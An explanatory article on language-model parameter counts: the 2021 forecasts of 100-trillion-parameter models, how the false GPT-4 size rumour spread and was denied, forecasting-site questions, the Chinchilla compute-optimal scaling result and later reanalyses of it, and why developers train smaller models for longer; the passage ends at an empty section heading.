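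Megatron-Turing NLG's gains over GPT-3 were mostly small for a model three times the size. In the scores Hoffmann and colleagues collected, its accuracy was 80.2 percent against GPT-3's 78.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and 82.0 against 81.0 on PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks. It gained 2.8 points on Winogrande, which tests what an ambiguous word refers to. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the score rose from 60.5 to 78.2. The two models also had different training text, so the larger size may not account for all of these gains.

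## What did people project, and where did the 100-trillion figure come from?

The hardware companies Nvidia and Cerebras did the most to popularize the idea of a model with 100 trillion parameters, both in 2021, but the number was already in circulation. In February 2020, when the largest dense language model had 17 billion parameters, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The figure matches the usual estimate of the number of synapses in the brain, which is probably why people kept choosing it. A remark by Cerebras's chief executive then led to a rumor that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. Millions of people saw that rumor more than a year after OpenAI's chief executive had first denied it.

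### Nvidia's forecast

In a keynote speech on April 12, 2021, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months (Rev, *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12*, 2021). He expected models with several trillion parameters "by next year" and models with more than 100 trillion by 2023. He added, as "a very loose comparison," that the brain has roughly 125 trillion synapses. The captions from NVIDIA (2021) have the same figures and dates.

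NVIDIA's accompanying slide plotted seven language models on a logarithmic scale, from ELMo, a 2018 model with 94 million parameters, to GPT-3. Huang's doubling time matches the growth between those two models. GPT-3 came 27 months after ELMo and had about 1,860 times as many parameters, so the parameter count doubled every 2.5 months, or grew 28-fold a year.

Huang's date implies slower growth than a doubling every two and a half months, or 28-fold a year. At that rate, models would have grown from GPT-3's size to 100 trillion parameters in April 2022. Reaching 100 trillion during 2023 required growth of between six- and elevenfold a year, depending on the month. The forecast therefore assumed some slowing, but the growth of dense models had already slowed more than that. When Huang spoke, GPT-3 was 11 months old, and a doubling every two and a half months would have produced a 3.7-trillion-parameter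 model. No dense model had passed 200 billion. Google's Switch Transformer came closer, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but it was not on the slide.

Huang also gave figures for estimating the cost. He said a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene, Nvidia's own machine and the world's fifth-fastest supercomputer at the time. Selene consisted of four SuperPODs, packaged data centers that Nvidia sold for up to $60 million each. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would need 100 times the arithmetic. Training it in the same time would take about 400 SuperPODs, or $24 billion at $60 million each. A mixture-of-experts model would have cost much less, but Huang did not say which kind he meant.

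He concluded that the world would need "lots of" SuperPODs, and in the same part of the speech he introduced Megatron, Nvidia's software for training giant models. A forecast of larger models was therefore a forecast of demand for Nvidia's products. That is a reason to discount it, though Nvidia presumably knew more than most outsiders about its customers' plans.

### Cerebras's hardware

The start-up Cerebras makes each of its computer chips from an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers cut into many chips. On August 24, 2021, it announced technology that would let one of its computers "support" models with up to 120 trillion parameters (Cerebras, 2021).

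The method keeps the parameters in a separate memory unit and sends them to the chip one layer at a time. The chip does the arithmetic for that layer, then receives the next. On the backward pass of training, the chip sends adjustments back to the memory unit, which updates the stored parameters. The chip never has to hold the whole model, so the memory unit's capacity limits the model's size.

The largest unit had 2.4 petabytes (2,400 terabytes) of memory. For 120 trillion parameters, that is 20 bytes per parameter, the same amount that Megatron-Turing NLG needed during training. The smallest unit, with 4 terabytes for 200 billion parameters, has the same ratio. The 120-trillion figure was thus the largest unit's memory divided by 20 bytes. A customer could not tell from it how long training such a model would take or how much text it would need.

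In Will Knight's Wired article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (2021), Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman acknowledged that the company had tested the system with "synthetic parameters," presumably placeholder numbers that fill the memory as a real model would. He said Cerebras had not trained a model of that size because none existed. Mike Demler, a chip analyst, told Knight that the system's real speed, efficiency and cost were still unclear.

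Feldman argued from past growth that customers would want such hardware. He told VentureBeat that models had become 1,000 times larger in two years and needed more than 1,000 times the compute, and he cited Google's 1.6-trillion-parameter model. The company's press release gave three years for the same thousandfold growth. The difference matters for a forecast, since a thousandfold rise is 32-fold a year over two years but tenfold a year over three.

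Parameter counts grew a thousandfold in two years if the comparison starts with GPT-2 and ends with Switch, but Switch is a mixture-of-experts model, so the computation per token did not grow a thousandfold.

### How the number became attached to GPT-4

Knight's article also contained the remark that started the rumor. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," Feldman said, adding that it would not be ready for several years. Feldman was speaking secondhand, and his company, Cerebras, hoped to sell hardware for large language models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an investor in Cerebras. Altman told Knight he was "optimistic" that a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would be smarter, though he found it hard to be sure. That model would have 17.5 trillion parameters, and Altman said nothing in the article to confirm Feldman's much higher figure.

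In September 2021 the writer Alberto Romero published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3." It drew about 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches. He later admitted in *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation* that he had stated the claim more firmly than Feldman had. He dropped Feldman's "about" from the headline and changed "several years" to "a few years" in the text. Romero also came to suspect that Feldman had meant a later model than the one OpenAI eventually called GPT-4.

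Altman rejected the number soon afterward, at an online meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. He did not want his remarks published, so the evidence is indirect. It supports the denial fairly well but does not establish his exact words. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that about 250 people attended and that Altman had a summary of the conversation taken down. Romero writes that Altman denied the figure there and asked the audience to keep his remarks private. Participants recalled that he contradicted Feldman's number when asked about it, although they disagreed about how accurate the circulating notes were on other points.

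Few people could quote the denial, so it did little to stop the rumor. In October 2021, Julien Simon of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, wrote in *Large Language Models* that GPT-4 was expected to have about 100 trillion parameters. He gave no source. Romero did not publish a correction until April 2022, and he repeated it in another article that November.

Public interest in OpenAI's next model rose sharply after the company released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Charts showing a small GPT-3 beside a huge GPT-4 had circulated for months, and they now spread much further. In a Twitter post from January 11, 2023, one user gave the two sizes as 175 billion and 100 trillion parameters and promised that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy." By Romero's count, two posts with such charts had a combined 5 million views. His April 2022 correction had about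 200,000, twice as many as his original article.

Altman responded later in January in an interview with StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that he called the number "complete bullshit" and said he had no idea where the rumors came from. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the chart on January 20.

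OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, and it never replaced the false figure with a correct one. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023), Sutskever said the main reason for the secrecy was competition. The most widely repeated unofficial estimate is about 1.8 trillion total parameters, less than a fiftieth of the rumored size.

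### Another Moore's law?

Simon's post was mainly about Megatron-Turing NLG, then a few days old. He wrote that language models had been growing tenfold a year and that this was starting to look like another Moore's law. (The original is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is only 1.4-fold growth a year.)

Tenfold was close to the actual average since GPT-2, though growth was slow for a stretch after GPT-3. Simon argued that developers should not want the growth to continue, and he did not predict that it would. He expected diminishing returns, higher costs and new risks. He estimated that repeating the training of Megatron-Turing NLG would require close to $100 million of servers and related equipment, an expense few organizations could justify. He recommended starting with the smallest existing model that was accurate enough and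 adapting it. One of his examples was T0, which beat GPT-3 on many tasks at a sixteenth of its size. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in small models, as Nvidia and Cerebras had in large ones. The post directed readers to the company's own models and its software for running them efficiently.

### What forecasting sites expected

Forecasters who had to give probabilities for GPT-4's size gave little weight to the 100-trillion rumor. On Metaculus' *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)*, the median forecast from 110 people was 3.6 trillion parameters, with half of the probability between 1.4 and 8.9 trillion. They assigned a 2.4 percent probability to more than 50 trillion.

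A second question, Beck's (2022) *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, ended with a median forecast of 1.77 trillion. That nearly matches the common unofficial estimate, but the question stayed open until January 2025, long after the estimate became public, so the match is weak evidence of foresight. Metaculus resolved both questions as ambiguous.

Barnett's question about a 100-trillion-parameter model, by contrast, resolved as yes on March 28, 2022, almost four years before its deadline. The community gave it a 90 percent probability, although some of that confidence may have come from late news. It most likely resolved because of BaGuaLu, a system for training mixture-of-experts models on a Chinese supercomputer, which its developers presented at a conference the following week.

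Ma, He and Qiu (2022) reported in *BAGUALU* that their system could train models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than a billion billion operations a second, and that it had "the capability" to train models with 174 trillion. According to The Decoder, the team trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters in its first test, while the two larger sizes demonstrated what the system could handle.

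The South China Morning Post then reported, without this distinction, that the team had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters. Members of the team later used similar words in Ma, Zhai and colleagues' *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*.

Both descriptions can be true in a sense, because a team can measure a system's speed after only a few training steps. Training a model to convergence makes it useful but takes vastly more computing time, because training continues until the loss has nearly stopped falling. The BaGuaLu team does not appear to have published test scores for a model with 174 trillion parameters, so the run is best counted as a demonstration of hardware and software.

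In January 2023 Metaculus opened a stricter version of the question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), on whether such a model would be trained before 2026. The community's estimate was 28 percent at one point, and by late 2025 the page for Barnett's original question listed the stricter one at 15 percent. Limiting the question to dense models had lowered the forecast from near certainty. No such model had become public by the deadline.

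The rules mattered just as much on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. In its market *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*, someone asked whether 1,400 merged copies of Llama 2, a Meta model with up to 70 billion parameters, would count after a little more training. The answer was yes, as long as the total reached 100 trillion. Even with such loose rules, the market's estimate was at one point just 6 percent, although Metaculus had settled a very similar question as yes in 2022.

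### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, April 2021: models with several trillion parameters by 2022 | Forecast | Right for mixture-of-experts models, wrong for dense ones |
| Huang, April 2021: models with over 100 trillion by 2023 | Forecast | Wrong, unless a demonstration run counts |
| Cerebras, August 2021: hardware for 120 trillion | Hardware capacity | Consistent with the memory on offer, but no public sign that anyone trained such a model on it |
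| Feldman, August 2021: about 100 trillion for GPT-4 | Secondhand report | Denied by Altman within weeks and again in 2023 |
| Simon, October 2021: tenfold growth a year so far | Description | Close for 2019 to 2021 as a whole |

Huang's nearer forecast came true within months if mixture-of-experts models count. Alibaba announced M6-10T, with 10 trillion total parameters, in October 2021, and years later a commenter on Manifold still called it the largest publicly known model. The largest dense model published in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

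His forecast for 2023 was far too high for any model that people could use. Epoch AI found that the leading language models became smaller in 2023 and had not come near even 10 trillion parameters. The forecast was also weak when he made it, because it needed growth to resume quickly after almost a year in which the record size for dense models had barely increased.

Cerebras's claim cannot fail in the same way, because a memory unit can have room for 120 trillion parameters even if nobody builds a model that large. It was a mistake to treat the announcement as evidence that someone soon would, though Feldman's remark about GPT-4 encouraged readers to do so.

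### The line after Megatron-Turing NLG

The table below extends Simon's tenfold growth from Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters. The last column shows the compute needed to train a dense model of each size on the same 270 billion tokens as Megatron-Turing NLG.

| October | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| 2022 | 5.3 trillion | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
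| 2023 | 53 trillion | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 530 trillion | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | 5.3 quadrillion | 8.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2026 | 53 quadrillion | 8.6 × 10²⁸ |

The line reaches 100 trillion parameters in January 2024, so Huang's date would have been slightly too early even if growth had continued at tenfold a year. By October 2026 the line reaches about 500 times the number of synapses in the brain. Training a model of that size at 20 bytes per parameter would fill the memory of 13 million 80-gigabyte GPUs. Metaculus users forecast slower growth. In 2025, their median answer to *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained before 2030 have?* (2020) was about one quadrillion, which the line passes in January 2025.

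The compute column held up much better at first. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the line implied 13.8 trillion parameters and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, Tamay (2022) had asked Metaculus users to forecast the compute. They predicted 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the site settled on 2.1 × 10²⁵ as the result. That result must rest on outside estimates, since OpenAI did not reveal how many chips it had used. If the unofficial figures for GPT-4 are about right, OpenAI used almost exactly as much compute as the line implied, for a model with about an eighth of the implied parameters, though a single model could match the line's compute by chance.

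## What did the 2022 compute-optimal result show?

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that developers had been building models several times too large for their compute. They calculated that the compute used for Gopher, DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model, would have been better spent on a model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Kaplan's rule had been to spend most of any added compute on size.

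### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of these models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann's team then used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes a training-curve method in which each of a fixed set of model sizes was trained four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. The method tracks how the loss fell as each run used more compute. At each of 1,500 compute levels, it picks the run with the lowest loss and records the model's size and the number of tokens processed by that point. The best size and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

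In the fixed-budget method, the researchers chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes and set the number of training tokens so that every run used the same amount of compute. The smallest models had too few parameters to make good use of all their text, and the largest were trained on too little, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. Across the budgets, the best parameter count grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best token count as compute to the power 0.51.

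For the formula method, they fitted one equation to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They imply exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

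The three answers are close, although they are not independent, because the formula method reuses the runs from the other two.

### Why parameters and tokens grow together

The formula turns the choice of size into a short calculation. A budget of C allows D = C/(6N) tokens, so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where a small change in N makes no difference, which happens when

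α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The left side measures the loss saved by making the model 1 percent larger, and the right side measures the loss added by cutting the text 1 percent to pay for it. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent on C is exactly one half, so the best model size grows as the square root of compute. The number of tokens, C/(6N), also grows as the square root, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every budget. A developer with four times the compute should double both the parameters and the tokens.

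If α and β differ, the term that shrinks faster needs a smaller share of new compute. With α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, extra parameters reduce their part of the loss faster than extra text reduces its part, so text gets the larger share and this method gives an exponent of 0.46 instead of 0.50. The difference grows over a long extrapolation. If compute increases a millionfold, a model grows 1,000-fold with an exponent of 0.50 and about 575-fold with 0.46.

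### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated Gopher's compute budget at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, using a fuller count of operations than the 6ND formula, which gives 5.0 × 10²³. For that budget, their three methods gave an optimal model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher.

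| Test | What it covers | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam-style questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h | reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA, with five examples | general knowledge | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| LAMBADA | the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag | sensible continuations | 80.8% | 79.2% |
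| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla scored about 67.5 percent on MMLU. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the test's 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its largest gains over Gopher were on tests of knowledge and reading, while its scores on common-sense tests were only slightly different. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on four of the five tests that allow a direct comparison, and lost by 0.2 points on the fifth, PIQA.

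In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla, which was smaller than GPT-3, passed the second figure 15 months early. The forecasters underestimated performance at a time when people extrapolating model size were overestimating parameter counts.

The comparison with Gopher is imperfectly controlled because DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and altered how the text was split into tokens. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and the precise copy lowered the loss on their own, so some of Chinchilla's advantage probably came from these changes. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, which raises the chance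 that its training data included some test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench than to tests of plain text prediction.

A smaller experiment gives a cleaner test of the two recommendations. For 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's formula recommends 4.68 billion parameters and the training-curve method recommends 2.86 billion. The researchers trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. However, Chinchilla and Gopher were their only comparable runs at large scale, and they had none at intermediate scales.

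### From budgets to model sizes

With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². The best parameter count for a compute budget C is then the square root of C/120.

| Budget | Compute (FLOP) | Actual parameters | Best parameters | Best tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 175 billion | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| Gopher | 5.76 × 10²³ | 280 billion | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion |
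| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 530 billion | 85 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| Hypothetical | 5 × 10²⁶ | none | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |

Megatron-Turing NLG was about six times too large for its training compute by the compute-optimal rule, and GPT-3 was more than three times too large. Developers had therefore moved further from the best size as they competed to build larger models in 2020 and 2021.

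Under the rule, model size drops sharply once, then grows again with compute, but more slowly than before. A developer following it would return to Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters at about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 39 times the compute used for that model. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model would be nearly four times as large as Megatron-Turing NLG. Kaplan's formula gives about 68 trillion parameters for that budget, which is far past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their equations to conflict.

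Under the rule, training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters takes 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 1.4 million times the compute of Megatron-Turing NLG. It also takes 2,000 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times what Chinchilla used. Someone who assumed in 2021 that developers would keep using about 270 billion tokens would have estimated 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same model. The 2022 result therefore raised the estimated compute for a well-trained model of this size by a factor of about 7,400.

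Hoffmann and colleagues also published projections for 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

| Method | Tokens for 1 trillion parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens for 10 trillion parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Training-curve | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 216 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Fixed-budget | 27 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 292 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
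| Formula | 94 trillion | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 1,426 trillion | 8.6 × 10²⁸ |

The 20-to-1 rule gives almost the same results as the training-curve method. The formula method gives several times more text, but most of that difference was later found to come from a fitting error. All of these figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, where the largest fixed budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size seemed to grow slightly more slowly at their highest budgets, which would make even these models too large.

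### Why Kaplan's exponents differed

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50, even though both teams trained transformers on web text and measured the same kind of loss. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually shrink the learning rate during training, and much of the improvement comes late, when the updates are small. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. A run stopped early on a long schedule has a higher loss than a run of the same length with a schedule planned for that length, which could make training on less text seem less effective than it is.

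Later experiments showed that this explanation, though plausible, was mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They aimed to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size. That adjustment had lowered the exponent to 0.73.

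| Setup on the RefinedWeb text collection | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method reproduced | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The output layer turns a model's internal result into a score for every item in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both size and compute. It is a small share of the total in a large model, but it accounted for about 90 percent of the arithmetic in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues studied. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so model size seems to rise more steeply as the compute budget grows.

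Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value. In Kaplan's setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was more than the smallest models should have used in all of training. The estimated optimal number of tokens was therefore too high for small models and grew too slowly with compute, which again made it appear that most additional compute should go to model size. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

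Kaplan's batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates. After tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size, Porian and colleagues reached an exponent of 0.497 on one text collection and 0.518 on another. They got these results without decaying the learning rate, which is strong evidence against DeepMind's explanation. Decay still lowers the loss, but it has little effect on the best split between parameters and tokens.

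*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Pearce and Song started from DeepMind's loss formula and asked what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured if it were true. They needed to know how many parameters Kaplan's count left out, and fitted this relation to DeepMind's list of models:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N leaves out the vocabulary table. The table adds about 10 million parameters to a model with 10 million others, but only about 54 million, or 3.5 percent of the total, to a model with 1.5 billion others. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a power law in Kaplan's units. They got an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with a corrected set. To check, they trained five tiny models. Those runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74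 without the table.

The two studies differ on how much the counting method explains. Pearce and Song treat it as the main cause, but Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song were matching Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73 and so had less to explain. Both studies agree that the schedule was a minor factor. Kaplan's exponent described small models fairly well when their parameters were counted in an unusual way. It caused problems when developers applied it to models a hundred times larger, where the omitted parameters hardly matter.

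Porian and colleagues tuned their optimizer for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result toward that ratio. They argue that the effect was small, and they found a similar ratio on a dataset they had not tuned for.

### Errors in the formula method

The formula was the least reliable part of DeepMind's work. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it for 245 training runs from a figure in DeepMind's paper. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's color. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

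| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes. The published paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller total made further improvement look negligible. The DeepMind team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper gave the size exponent a range of only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have needed about 600,000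 training runs.

The correction strengthened the main result. The original formula had disagreed with the other two methods, but the new constants agree with them and with the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. For 1 trillion parameters, the formula now gives about 16 trillion tokens instead of 94 trillion. The constants are still imprecise, with a standard error on B of about 1,300, but the size exponent is better determined, at 0.51 give or take 0.02.

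The corrected formula also predicts how much each of the two reducible parts contributed to the loss of the large models of 2020 and 2021. The table lists these predictions.

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.191 |
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.178 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |

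These figures treat all four models as if they had trained on DeepMind's text. Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and its sum is 0.014 lower, but the larger part of the sum, which comes from limited text, is slightly higher. Chinchilla lost some of the benefit of size but gained more than it lost by training on more text.

The formula also predicts that loss changes little near the best model size. With Gopher's budget, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would have a loss only about 0.003 higher than a 70-billion-parameter model. Missing the best size by a factor of four, as Gopher did, raises the loss far more than missing it by a factor of two. Because models slightly larger or smaller than the best size perform almost equally well, the exact best ratio of tokens to parameters is hard to measure.

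### How firm is the 20-to-1 ratio?

Kaplan's experience suggested that DeepMind's result might also depend on how parameters are counted. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper did not match the model designs listed beside them. Counts calculated the standard way differed from the published ones for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. They refitted the formula with the published counts, the standard counts, and a third set that nearly matched the published ones. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time, and it changed least as compute grew when they used the standard counts.

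The study, a reanalysis of DeepMind's runs, also tested deliberately wrong parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters from every model distorted the result more, because it affects small models most. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters moved α between 0.20 and 0.48, and the best ratio then rose or fell with compute. Subtracting a constant resembles Kaplan's omission of the vocabulary table and likewise favors larger models at large budgets. The rule therefore holds despite ordinary counting errors, but because the study used only DeepMind's runs, it cannot show that other text or other model designs would give the same ratio.

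Evidence is mixed on whether the best model size depends on the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget method on two other collections and found size exponents of 0.50 for C4, a set of web pages, and 0.53 for computer code. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that better text favors larger models and fewer tokens per parameter, with an exponent of 0.578 on a collection called OpenWebText2. If compute grows a thousandfold, that exponent leads to models 1.7 times larger than an exponent of 0.50 does. Porian and colleagues found only 0.518 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs were long enough to repeat the text, which makes added tokens less useful, so DeepSeek's higher exponent may not come from better text.

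A more basic challenge is to the formula's shape. It adds a size term and a text term, which implies that a larger model helps equally whether it trains on much text or little. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested this in *Skaling* (2026), using 404 training runs from an earlier study and 134 of their own at Meta. They found that increasing size and text together helped more than the formula allows. The formula predicted well for models with a moderate number of tokens per parameter but was off by several percent for those with very few or very many. Megatron-Turing NLG had only half a token per parameter, so its row in the table above is the least certain.

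Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as DeepMind's. The two sets of runs gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula cut the error for the largest Meta runs from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. On DeepMind's original measurements, k was much closer to 1, and DeepMind's formula did about as well as the new one.

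Under the new formula, the best number of tokens per parameter falls by about 22 percent for each tenfold increase in compute on the earlier study's runs, but rises by roughly 18 percent on Meta's own runs. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design, so a constant ratio of 20 to 1 is probably not a universal law.

An error in the ratio of tokens to parameters has a smaller effect on forecasts of model size, because the best size is inversely proportional to the square root of the ratio. Moving from 20 to 40 tokens per parameter makes the best model only 29 percent smaller. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 100,000 times as much compute as these experiments. At that scale, the falling trend would make the best model about 1.9 times as large as a constant ratio would, and the rising trend would make it about a third smaller. If 20 to 1 is right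 at the scale of the experiments, the range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 trillion parameters, far below the 68 trillion from Kaplan's formula.

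## Why did developers then train models smaller than the compute-optimal size?

The 2022 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it leaves out the cost of running the finished model. A company with a popular chatbot pays that cost on every token, and smaller models cost less to run. From early 2023, developers therefore trained many models that were smaller than the rule recommends, on much more text. This is called overtraining, which means only that a model is trained on more tokens than the compute-optimal number. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter instead of the rule's 20.

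### Adding the cost of use

If T is the number of tokens a model processes after its release, in prompts and answers together, its lifetime compute is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

A smaller N lowers both terms, but the developer must then raise D to keep the loss the same. DeepMind's researchers had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, which they first presented in 2023, reversed the problem. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and D with the lowest lifetime compute. Using the loss formula from 2022, the answer satisfies

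α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + T/3D)

If the model is never used, T is zero and the equation reduces to the compute-optimal condition. When T is three times D, running the model has taken as much compute as training it, and the bracket equals 2. The ratio of loss from limited size to loss from limited text should then be twice what the 2022 rule sets. The equation has no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

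If a model will be used at all, the size that minimizes total compute for training and use is smaller than the compute-optimal size, which minimizes only the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Because training compute is at its minimum there, a model 1 percent smaller takes almost no extra compute to train to the same loss, but 1 percent less to run.

The calculation requires the developer to estimate T before training starts. It also assumes that two equally good models will get the same amount of use, whatever their size. Sardana and colleagues note that a smaller model may be used more because it responds faster.

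### Matching Chinchilla with half the parameters

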